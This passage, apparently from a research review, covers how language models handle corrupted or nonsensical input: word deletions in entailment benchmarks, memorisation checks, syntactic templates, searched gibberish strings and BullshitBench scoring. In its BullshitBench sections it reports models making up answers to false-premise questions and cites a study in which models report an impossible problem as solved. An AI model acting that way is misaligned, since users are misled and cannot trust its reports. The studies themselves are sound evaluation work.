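| Pronouns | 20,526 | 82.0% |
| Adverbs | 17,639 | 72.4% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 183,498 | 52.9% |

BERT still labeled seven in ten pairs correctly with every noun deleted. Deleting adverbs lowered accuracy almost as much, though they are less than a quarter as common as nouns. This may be partly because taggers usually class "not" and "never" as adverbs, and negation is one of the strongest cues to contradiction in MNLI.

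Talman and colleagues describe many of the noun-less pairs as almost unintelligible, but they did not report a test with people. Some of their examples are easy. The premise that goes with "The was 6" describes someone as "hardly more than five, four", and the mismatch between the numbers suggests a contradiction. In another pair, the premise ends in "not all are" and the hypothesis is "Every single is a", so a reader can label it without knowing what it is about. Others are impossible to label, such as the premise "The, or Where the?" with the hypothesis "The of saving". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis later wrote that human readers found many such items difficult or impossible to label, but they gave no figures.

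A follow-up paper, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022), repeated the deletions on eight tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy fell from 87.9% to 72.9% without nouns and to 77.6% without verbs. On film reviews, deleting the nouns lowered accuracy only from 94.6% to 87.3%, because words such as "awful" still show the reviewer's opinion. On RTE, a small entailment dataset with two labels, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing.

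They also tested whether RoBERTa might be filling in the missing words, as it was pre-trained to do. In sentences from a paraphrase dataset, it guessed a hidden noun correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was whole, and 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing too. For verbs, the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%. RoBERTa may therefore have filled in some of the missing words in the main experiment, much as a person would. But guessing was easier in this test because it marked the hidden word's position, which the main experiment did not.

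### Measuring how much performance is left

Memorisation is a new possible explanation for the large language models of 2026, which may have seen MNLI in training and recognise a pair even when its nouns have been deleted. To distinguish memorisation from the use of cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight LLMs and, for comparison, fine-tuned encoders.

Models start from different accuracies, and guessing is worth more on some tasks than on others, so raw drops are hard to compare. They therefore use the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

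R = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

R is 100 if the damage costs nothing and 0 if the model falls to chance. On MNLI, chance is 33.3%. RoBERTa scores 87.8% on clean pairs, which is 54.5 points above chance, and its R without nouns is 72. It keeps 72% of those 54.5 points, or about 39.2, which puts its accuracy at about 72.5%. (The measured figure is 72.8%, and the difference is rounding.)

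The same formula gives RoBERTa-large an R of about 59 on the older scrambling results, since it labelled about 67% of Sinha and colleagues' scrambled MNLI versions correctly. Four open LLMs scored between 32 and 52 when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words. The two studies shuffled somewhat differently, but LLMs don't seem less sensitive to word order than the encoders were.

R is less reliable when a model does badly on the clean input. If the model's clean accuracy is only 12 points above chance, a one-point change in accuracy changes R by 8, so small differences in R on hard datasets mean little.

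### When the model keeps giving one answer

Damaged input also pushes LLMs towards a single label. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% of MNLI pairs, up from 63% on clean pairs. Its accuracy then falls close to chance, even if its scores still distinguish between the pairs.

To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recentre the scores. For each kind of damage, they subtract each label's average score over all the pairs, then pick the label with the highest result. This doesn't use the correct labels. Suppose the averages are 3 for neutral, 1 for contradiction and 1 for entailment. Without the correction, a pair with scores of 3.1, 2.5 and 0.9 would be classed as neutral. After subtraction, the scores are 0.1, 1.5 and −0.1, so the answer becomes contradiction, the label whose score is furthest above its average.

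Recentring can change the results substantially. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs with the nouns removed. It retained 22% of its above-chance performance on raw answers, but 49% after recentring.

Recentred scores measure how much information about the label survives in the model's calculation, not whether the model detected the damage. A model that answered "neutral" to every broken pair would be doing what Sinha and colleagues suggest a sensible model might do, but recentring would remove that behaviour from the results. The study doesn't report which label the models drifted towards, so it is unclear whether the drift reflected caution or an arbitrary preference. Someone using the model would get its raw answers, not the recentred ones.

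### MNLI and ANLI

The table shows what each system retained after the researchers deleted all nouns from both sentences. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 provide no label scores, so their figures come from raw answers and may be too low.

| Model | MNLI, clean accuracy | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, clean accuracy | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
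| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

The systems that answer directly all retain 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to fool a model and so had reason to avoid the usual clues to the answer. Size makes little difference. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data and retain almost the same share on MNLI, though one has over four times as many parameters as the other.

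Grok 4.7, which can't run without reasoning first, is the exception. It retains nearly as much accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI, scoring about 50% on each without nouns. One model tested on 400 pairs per dataset isn't enough to show that reasoning is the cause, but the result suggests that the contrast may be weaker in models that reason.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the contrast to cues in MNLI that survive the deletion. The results for other word classes partly support this. When adverbs are deleted, the open LLMs retain more of their performance on ANLI (82% to 84%) than on MNLI (73% to 77%), as expected if "not" and "never" are stronger cues to the answer in MNLI. But ANLI may also depend more on nouns because its first two rounds use Wikipedia passages, which are full of names and dates. Deleting numbers barely lowers the open models' performance on MNLI but removes about 30% of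 their above-chance performance on ANLI, and a careful reader would probably show the same pattern.

GPT-4o's ANLI results may also reflect background knowledge. It retains 37% of its above-chance performance without the premise, but only 26% with both sentences present and their nouns deleted. The model may be able to use background knowledge to judge a hypothesis about a named person, but not once the name is deleted.

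### Testing for memory

If models do well on damaged MNLI pairs because they remember the originals, they should show signs of having seen MNLI, and damage should lower their accuracy less on familiar pairs than on unfamiliar ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for such signs in three ways.

The researchers first hid a word in each sentence pair and asked Qwen to restore it. Qwen succeeded surprisingly often, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the pair, Qwen restored them about as often on MNLI (29%) as on ANLI (27% to 34%).

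They also measured the probability the model assigned to each text's least likely words, which should be higher for a familiar text. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two rounds of ANLI, rather than MNLI, looked the most familiar. Qwen showed no such pattern.

OLMo's training data is public, so the third check searched it for the datasets' text, using strings of 13 consecutive words. The search found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of those from MNLI. It found just 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses from either dataset. The training data evidently included many of the Wikipedia passages behind ANLI, but few of the test pairs. Without nouns, OLMo did worse on ANLI, the dataset with more of its text in the training data.

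Finally, they compared the pairs whose premises turned up in the search to the other pairs, across four models, four datasets and five kinds of damage. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 7 of these 80 comparisons, and about four would do so by chance. The differences went in both directions. The search used an earlier OLMo version's data and would miss paraphrased copies. This evidence counts against memory as the main explanation, at least for the open models, but doesn't prove that the models never saw MNLI.

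### Testing for cues

To test the other explanation, the researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier on MNLI hypotheses alone. It labelled 54.3% of test hypotheses correctly, similar to the 2018 classifiers. They called the pairs it labelled correctly easy and the rest hard. If the models rely on the same cues as the classifier, damaging the text should reduce their accuracy less on easy pairs than on hard ones, but only when the damage leaves the cues in place.

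Deleting nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's score 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones. This gap was 10.2 points when the words were shuffled and 18.1 points when the premise was removed. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern. But keeping only nouns and verbs lowered scores 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy pairs than on hard ones. That deletion removes "not", "no" and "never", which are many of the cues.

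The results for the other LLMs fit the prediction less well. Muse Glimmer showed the effect for only two kinds of damage, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. With nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs than on hard ones, the opposite of the prediction. These models may use cues that the simple classifier doesn't capture, such as words shared by the two sentences. They may also have memorized parts of MNLI, which outsiders can't check because the developers don't publish the training data.

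### Pairs that no model had seen

The researchers therefore wrote 368 new pairs. The premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most of them, two LLMs outside the test, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. The MNLI-style ones follow MNLI's original instructions and examples, and the cue-free ones follow instructions that rule out the best-known giveaways. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which every label matched the intended one. This left 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-free pairs. (The other 52 match sentences from old and new versions of the same article.)

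The styles differ as intended. Negation words appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and none of the cue-free ones. The hypothesis-only classifier, trained on MNLI, also does much better on the MNLI-style examples.

| | MNLI-style | Cue-free |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the hypothesis-only classifier | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| R without nouns, range over eight LLMs | 50 to 75 | 37 to 57 |
| R without nouns, average | 61 | 48 |
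| R with only nouns and verbs, range over seven LLMs | 42 to 59 | 62 to 74 |
| R with only nouns and verbs, average | 50 | 69 |

All eight LLMs retain more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs when the nouns are missing. Memorization can't explain this, because the pairs are new. Among the MNLI-style pairs, the models lose 11 to 28 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones, and the difference is statistically reliable for seven of the eight models, including GPT-4o and Grok. So models that showed no clear effect on MNLI itself do benefit from the kind of cue found in it.

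When only nouns and verbs remain, the order reverses in all seven models tested. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this as a sign that the models had relied on the deleted function words as cues. But deleting "not" also changes a sentence's meaning. If "The man is not sleeping" contradicts a premise, "man is sleeping" probably agrees with it, so a model that understood both sentences perfectly would give them different labels. The reversal shows that the models use words such as "not", but it doesn't show whether they learned an association or read the sentences correctly. The results without a premise are better evidence of an association, because the hypothesis then has nothing to contradict.

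The averages also suggest that these cues explain only part of the contrast between MNLI and ANLI. Without nouns, the eight LLMs retain 61% on average on the new MNLI-style pairs, 48% on the cue-free ones and 25% on ANLI. Removing the known cues therefore accounts for 13 points of the difference, and another 23 points separate the cue-free pairs from ANLI. The cue-free pairs may still contain less obvious cues. They are also very easy, since the models label 93% to 98% of the intact pairs correctly, and they may contain more redundant information than ANLI's long passages.

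Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge weaknesses in the new pairs. Most have only one human label, none of the volunteers was a native speaker of English, and the cue-free hypotheses are also longer. The volunteers judged only the intact pairs, so it is unknown how well people would do on the cue-free pairs without nouns. A model that retains half of its performance there may not be doing anything a person couldn't.

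### When the model knows the answer already

Deleting words can leave more than cues behind. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested models on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages with each question. They corrupted only the passages, not the questions.

A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer (64.5% against 64.9%), so the wording of the questions contains no obvious cues. Yet five LLMs retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence. On MNLI, the same models retained 26% to 51% without the premise. They could probably answer the biomedical questions without evidence because they had already learned a good deal of biomedicine. They did about as well on questions from after their training as on older ones, at least when the question asked for a fact rather than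 yes or no.

These figures, unlike the others, are AUC scores. AUC is the chance that a model gives "yes" a higher score on a question whose answer is yes than on one whose answer is no, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers use it because most of the models answer "yes" more often as the evidence gets worse. That would distort their accuracy, but a general preference for "yes" doesn't affect AUC.

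With only the nouns and verbs of the evidence left, the models retained 83% to 96%, compared with 38% to 47% on MNLI. Someone who looked only at this result might conclude that the models can answer medical questions from a list of nouns and verbs. Most of the performance was there without the list. But the list did contribute something. Measured from the score without evidence, the nouns and verbs preserved 51% to 73% of what the full evidence added for four of the models. (GPT-4o's figure was lower and very uncertain, because it gained so little from the evidence in the first place.)

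### Letting the model reply in its own words

In most of these experiments, the model had to choose a label and could not object to the input. Adeyemi and colleagues' *CAVEWOMAN* let eight LLMs reply freely to questions with whole word classes deleted. GPT-5.4's scores on maths and science questions fell steeply as more classes were deleted, but the other models' results show why those drops are hard to interpret.

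One of their benchmarks, BoolQ, asks yes/no questions about a passage, such as "is harry potter and the escape from gringotts a roller coaster ride". Without articles, prepositions and conjunctions, this would read "is harry potter escape gringotts roller coaster ride", which is still clear. The average message is 117 tokens long, so the deletions evidently affected the passages too. Adeyemi and colleagues report these accuracies:

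| Model | Whole | Function words deleted | Only nouns, verbs and numbers | Only nouns and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9% | 77.2% | 46.4% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 77.0% | 38.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 74.1% | 35.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4% | 60.9% | 15.9% | 1.0% |

If chance is 50%, Haiku and Sonnet retain about 83% of their above-chance performance when function words are removed, and GPT-4o retains about 77%. These results are unsurprising, because the messages are still fairly readable without those words.

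Like GPT-5.4's science scores, the figures in the last column are far below chance because the scoring program could not find an answer in most replies. At first sight, the models seem to have noticed the damage and declined to answer.

However, the shrinking limit on reply length may explain much of the collapse. Haiku's replies to whole questions on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, averaged 170 tokens under a limit of 400. With only nouns and numbers left in the question, the replies averaged 147 tokens under a limit of 150, so most must have reached the limit. Many replies to whole questions would have reached it too. At a stricter level, the limit was 20 tokens and the average reply was exactly 20.

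The scoring also causes problems on intact questions. Haiku got only 22.4% of intact maths problems right with a plain prompt, but 95.1% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final line with the answer. With the plain prompt, its score rose slightly, to 24.6%, when the function words were deleted.

Deleting the function words also made most models' replies longer. Across the five benchmarks, GPT-5.4 used 18 more tokens on average, Sonnet 13 and Haiku 10, while GPT-4o's replies stayed the same length. The extra words could be remarks about the odd wording, attempts to restore the question, or longer explanations. Replies that reach the length limit count as wrong in the accuracy score whether the model was asking for the missing words or working towards an answer, although only the first is a sign that it noticed the damage.

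## Do language models give real answers to gibberish?

A language model answered the nonsensical question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France". The question has the same sequence of word classes as "Where is Paris located?": an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, use this example to introduce the hypothesis that a model might learn to associate this sequence with questions about countries and reply with a country whatever the words mean.

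A simpler explanation is that the answer comes from "Paris", the only informative word in the gibberish. A person who had to reply would probably say "France" too. To find out whether the sentence pattern matters, researchers have to change the pattern and keep the name.

### A sentence pattern for every subject

Some sentence patterns are much more common in one subject area than in others. Shaib and colleagues call a frequent sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. They count a template as a spurious cue to a subject area if it appears significantly more often there than in the training data as a whole.

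To test whether LLMs learn such cues, they built a dataset in which the link was perfect. They took pairs of names and facts, such as Paris and France, from a collection based on Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own template. The model had to supply the last word. They kept the wording vague because a phrase such as "is located in" would have revealed the subject area. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open LLM, on 21,606 of these sentences.

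They tested the models on five versions of each template. The examples below are for countries.

| Version | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | nothing | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | words replaced with similar ones | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | words replaced with opposites | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
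| Disfluent | words replaced with random ones of the same class | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
| Paraphrase | same meaning, different sequence of word classes | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

They also put each pair into templates from other subject areas, for example Paris and France into the template for artistic genres. A model that used only the name would do equally well with the right or wrong template, while one that used the template would do worse with the wrong one.

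### What the models did with random words

The table shows how often the three fine-tuned OLMo 2 Instruct models gave the right answer.

| Version | Template from the same subject area | Template from another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 92–94% | 40–51% |
| Synonym | 91–93% | 40–43% |
| Antonym | 90–93% | 41–56% |
| Disfluent | 13–24% | 24–27% |
| Paraphrase | 53–84% | 44–63% |

The models seldom did what the Paris example suggests. With random words in the right pattern, they gave the correct answer at most 24% of the time. They did slightly better with random words in a pattern from another subject area, but they should have done worse if the sequence of word classes had triggered "France". The few correct answers to gibberish therefore probably came from the name alone. These figures don't support the claim in Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that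 makes LLMs less reliable*, that LLMs "often" still answered correctly when the question was complete nonsense.

The antonym results look more troubling, and Shaib and colleagues take them as a sign that syntax can override meaning. But the example in the table is a double negative. If Paris lacks a detachment from something, Paris is attached to it, so a careful reader might also finish the sentence with "France". The antonym version also keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the training sentence, whereas the disfluent version keeps only "to". The models may have responded to these small words rather than to the sequence of word classes. Accuracy collapsed on the disfluent version, which has the full sequence but almost nothing else from the original.

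The fall from over 90% to between 40% and 51% on the exact wording shows that the models used the sentence around the name. But in this dataset, nothing else indicated which type of fact to supply, so a model that learned to use the template had learned a real pattern in the data. Without that pattern, "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" could end with London, England or Europe. One model wrote "England", which counted as wrong because the expected answer was "London". The experiment shows that LLMs can learn a link between template and answer type when the link is perfect. It provides little evidence about ordinary text, where words such as "located" usually make the question clear.

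### Gibberish instructions for an entailment task

Shaib and colleagues also tested LLMs without this special training, using datasets that included e-SNLI, which adds written explanations to SNLI's entailment pairs. Judging by their published examples from another dataset, they changed the instruction but not the text or the list of possible labels. So the model may have had a complete premise and hypothesis even when the instruction was gibberish.

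Because the researchers couldn't see the training data for most of the models, they defined "same subject area" by the model's own success. A template counted as belonging to a pair's area if the model labelled the pair correctly with the exact version of that template, and as foreign if it didn't.

| Model | Synonyms, same area | Synonyms, other area | Random words, same area | Random words, other area |
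|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 61% | 46% | 33% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 81% | 60% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 22% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 21% | 89% | 74% |

GPT-4o was twice as accurate with a gibberish instruction as with a sensible rewording of the original. It could have worked out the task from the two sentences and the three labels, but that doesn't explain why it did worse with a sensible instruction. The scoring may be partly responsible, because the researchers searched each reply for the correct label, so a rambling reply that mentioned several labels might have counted as correct.

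Llama 4's results hardly changed between templates, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as memorisation. But a model that ignored the broken instruction and compared the two sentences would produce the same pattern.

How the subject areas are defined also makes the differences hard to interpret. The "other area" column contains only cases the model got wrong with the original wording, so we would expect lower scores there even if templates were unrelated to subject areas. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they can't confirm that these models were trained on the datasets. They also did not test reasoning models.

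### Strings that models can translate back

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for versions of a sentence that seem unreadable to people but that LLMs can translate back into the original. This is the reverse of substituting random words, which destroys a sentence's meaning but keeps its grammar.

The search starts with the words of a normal sentence in random order, plus some exclamation marks. It then repeatedly tries replacements for single tokens, each time keeping the one that makes two small LLMs, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, most likely to reproduce the original sentence when told to translate the string. For the finished strings, the translation matched the original exactly in 56% of one dataset and 66% of another.

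Duan and colleagues then gave LLMs the strings, along with plain-English questions about the strings. The first dataset has 100 short statements about invented companies and people, so a model can't answer from memory. The second has 100 of the easier problems from GSM8K, a primary-school maths dataset. The table shows the average accuracy of five LLMs, including GPT-4o, that were not used in the search.

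| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Searched strings | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The strings work on models with different designs and training, so their effect isn't limited to the two networks used in the search. The results vary a lot, though. On the invented facts, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 with the searched strings, while Llama 3 8B scored only 0.63.

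Because the shuffled strings contain all the original words, their difference from the searched strings must come from something useful that the search added, perhaps a better order or symbols that help separate the important words from the rest. So the models don't treat the text as just an unordered list of words, which fits the earlier finding that shuffling entailment pairs lowers accuracy.

### How much of the original is left

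One arithmetic problem says that Carly collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The string that the search found for this problem begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly", and later includes bits of computer code and German. It contains every word and number of the original at least once, although it looks like gibberish. A patient reader could pick out "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "arms", 7, 5 and 14, and might well work out the right answer, 49 arms.

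Duan and colleagues found that LLMs do something similar. They removed each token in turn and measured how much the model's final internal vector changed, much as input reduction measures a word's importance. For Llama 3 8B, removing tokens from the original sentence mostly changed the vector more than removing the added ones. They concluded that the model filters out the noise and keeps the keywords. When they ran the search without the original words, the resulting strings worked much worse.

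The strings therefore do have content, and are very different from the single word "did" that Feng and colleagues' question-answering model received. How odd a text looks is a poor guide to how much information it contains. When Duan and colleagues deleted all but the most influential 70% of tokens, the starfish problem became "Carly collected7 starfish5 arms each and one seastar arms." This is much easier to read than the searched string, but the number 14 is gone, so nobody could solve the problem. On the arithmetic problems, Llama 3 70B scored 0.24 with text shortened this way and 0.75 with the searched strings.

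The plain-English questions also help the model. For example, one question about the invented statement "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative" asks which company launched such an initiative. The question repeats everything except the name, so the model only has to find something that looks like a company name in the string. For arithmetic questions, it also has to work out which number belongs to which object, which probably explains some of the lower scores.

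Duan and colleagues also claim that the models put the keywords back into the right order, but the evidence for this is weaker. They found that the model's internal representations of the string and of the original sentence became sharply more similar once the model had read the relevant words of the question. This suggests that the question helps the model interpret the string. But when they converted the internal vectors into words for a problem about someone selling geckos, the result included "sold twice sold twice sold last twice year sold", which has some of the right words next to each other but is not a restored sentence.

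The strings also carry enough information to be useful in training. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, replacing the instructions with searched strings and leaving the answers in normal English. Llama 3 70B then averaged 0.748 on MixEval, a benchmark that combines questions from many sources, compared with 0.760 after training on normal instructions and 0.631 with blank ones. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.605 with either searched strings or normal instructions and 0.582 with blank ones, so most of what it learned must have come from the answers.

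The paper calls the strings incomprehensible to people but reports no test of this, so we can't tell how much better LLMs are than people at reading them. LLMs are certainly faster at picking keywords out of a mass of symbols.

Text can also affect a model's answers without carrying any information about the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable system prompts (general instructions that come before the user's question) that had nothing to do with the task. With the best of these, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% with prompts optimised for each benchmark and 59.8% with a standard request to reason step by step. The model still received the complete question every time, so the irrelevant text changed how it answered but did not replace the question. The main comparison also has no run without a system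 prompt, so the irrelevant prompts may have helped, or the standard ones may have done harm.

### Fluent questions that rest on nonsense

A question can be grammatical and still make no sense. Someone might ask how to measure the "fiduciary intensity" of a paragraph in a company's board resolution, although lawyers have no such measure. No words are missing or out of order, so a model has to know something about the subject to notice the problem, and many people would miss it too.

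Nonsense is also harder to identify than it seems. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) had people rate 200 sentences from datasets of implausible or meaningless text on a scale from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense). The average rating was about 3.9, and it rose to about 5.4 when an LLM supplied a context. For example, "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from 1 to 6 after one model described lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to run. The raters agreed with each other only weakly, so the scores for individual sentences are rough.

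Two small LLMs rated the same sentences as less sensible than people did, so LLMs can label a sentence as nonsense when asked to. But they may not object when a user asks them something nonsensical and expects an answer.

Peter Gostev built BullshitBench to test this, and describes it under the account name petergpt, in *BullshitBench v2*. It has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They use real technical terms and 13 kinds of nonsense, such as a plausible framework that doesn't exist or a real mechanism applied where it can't work. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each reply:

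- "clear pushback" (2 points) if the model clearly rejects the premise
- "partial challenge" (1 point) if it points out problems but still works with the premise
- "accepted nonsense" (0 points) if it treats the question as valid

Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, published results in 2026 for 88 combinations of a model and a reasoning setting. The share of replies with clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

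| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

Larger models tend to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, ranks far below the smaller Qwen. Arena concludes that noticing nonsense depends on how a developer trains its models. It also concludes that OpenAI's and Google's models have not improved much, which is odd given its own figures. OpenAI's models went from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4, and Google's went from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro before falling to 37%.

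The percentages also leave out partial challenges, the middle grade. The chat version of GPT-5.5, which Gostev added in May 2026, clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted the nonsense in 27. By the main measure it rejects about a third of the nonsense, but it objected at least partly to almost three quarters of the questions.

### Noticing a problem and refusing to answer

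The most detailed criticism of the grading is Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an analysis of 8,000 published replies. It argues that the benchmark measures whether a model refuses to go along with nonsense, although its charts call this the "detection rate". When asked about fiduciary intensity, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was "not a standard legal term", but then proposed a definition and a scoring system. Although the reply identified at least part of the problem, all three judges gave it zero, the same grade as a reply that identified none of it.

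To find out how common this is, Ashita Orbis searched the zero-point replies for phrases such as "not a real concept". They appeared in 194 of 3,242, or about 6%. A broader search that included words such as "metaphor" matched 25%, but those words were more common in the failed replies than in the successful ones, so they are poor evidence that a model had noticed anything. Giving one point to each of the 194 replies would raise OpenAI's average from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. The criticism is right in principle, but on this evidence it explains very little of the difference between the companies. (A search for phrases can't find cases in which a model noticed the problem and didn't mention it.)

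Strict grading also has a good justification, which Ashita Orbis accepts. A user who asks about a made-up medical concept and gets a treatment plan may follow it, even if one sentence of the reply calls the concept unusual. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that language models respond to factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively, which suggests that a half-hearted objection may not help the user much. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that models can recognize that such a problem is impossible and still report it as solved.

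The judges agree reasonably well with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, is 0.796 when it takes the order of the three possible grades into account. The judges disagreed on 30% of the replies, and GPT-5.2 graded OpenAI's models more generously than the other two judges did. Averaging the three judges' grades reduces this effect. The analysis also needs some caution, because Ashita Orbis describes it in *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* as the product of an afternoon with an AI coding tool.

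### Does reasoning help?

Arena found that reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help models detect nonsense, and that it lowered the rate of clear pushback in several model families. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they get, so the extra reasoning goes into producing an answer rather than checking the question.

Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of configurations that differed only in their level of reasoning. More reasoning raised the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. The average changes were mostly small on the scale from 0 to 2. Scores rose by 0.04 for Anthropic's models and fell by 0.09 for OpenAI's, but fell by 0.27 for Moonshot's Kimi models.

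The proposed explanation is that reasoning makes many models write longer replies, and the grading rules penalise replies in which the answer outweighs the objection. Replies did tend to score lower when reasoning made them longer, but the correlation was only −0.38. Changes in length therefore account for about 14% (the square of the correlation) of the variation in the changes in score. Length may not be the cause, since a model that accepts the premise has more to write about.

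One example in the analysis, a legal question that has no answer, supports Arena's explanation better. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro began its reply with "There is zero attributable elasticity" and got full marks. With reasoning, it tried harder to answer, calling the question "magnificent" and building a reply from several psychological theories. Ashita Orbis sees a deeper understanding in the second reply, but nothing in the quoted part suggests that Gemini had noticed a problem.

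### The missing sensible questions

All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. To show that a model can tell nonsense from sense, a test also needs valid questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions that rest on a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist, and 150 answerable questions. The model made up answers to 69% of the false-premise questions and refused only 0.7% of the answerable ones, so it was not cautious in general. A Gemma model made up answers to about 26% of the same false-premise questions, and a Llama model to about 13%.

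Models also make the opposite mistake. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying the sum was incorrect and then giving 5+8=13 as the correct answer. The model evidently had the right sum, so something about the question's form must have triggered the contradiction. They built an automated search for prompts that cause such errors and kept the 75 worst cases for each model. Unwarranted contradictions made up 52% of these cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1, 12% for Gemini 3 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5.

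The search looked specifically for failures, so these aren't everyday error rates. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the highest-scoring models on BullshitBench, and some of its success there may come from a general readiness to contradict the user. Adding genuine questions with equally obscure terminology to the benchmark would show how much of its success comes from that readiness.

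## Why are models confident on fragments, and can training change that?

DrQA had to pick a span even when the question was just "did", but it didn't have to give that span a probability of 0.91. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to one but doesn't determine how evenly they are spread. An entailment model given only "dancing" as its hypothesis could assign each of its three labels a probability of one third. To explain why models don't do this, we have to look at their training.

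### What the training loss leaves out

Developers usually train classifiers by maximum likelihood, which means making the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. This lowers the average loss, −log p(correct label). Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on an example from 0.105 to 0.010, and the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1. Less confident predictions reduce the average loss only when similar inputs have different labels, because confident predictions then add a large loss on the examples the model gets wrong.

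SNLI and the original SQuAD contain hardly any broken sentences. Suppose two entailment models give identical probabilities on every training pair, but for the one-word hypothesis "dancing", one gives contradiction a probability near one and the other gives each label one third. Their training losses are equal, so training does not favour the less confident one. A network's response to a one-word hypothesis is a side effect of what it learned from whole sentences. Feng and colleagues compare their fragments to the "rubbish examples" of image recognition, such as pure noise that a network confidently classifies as some object.

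### Why calibration doesn't help

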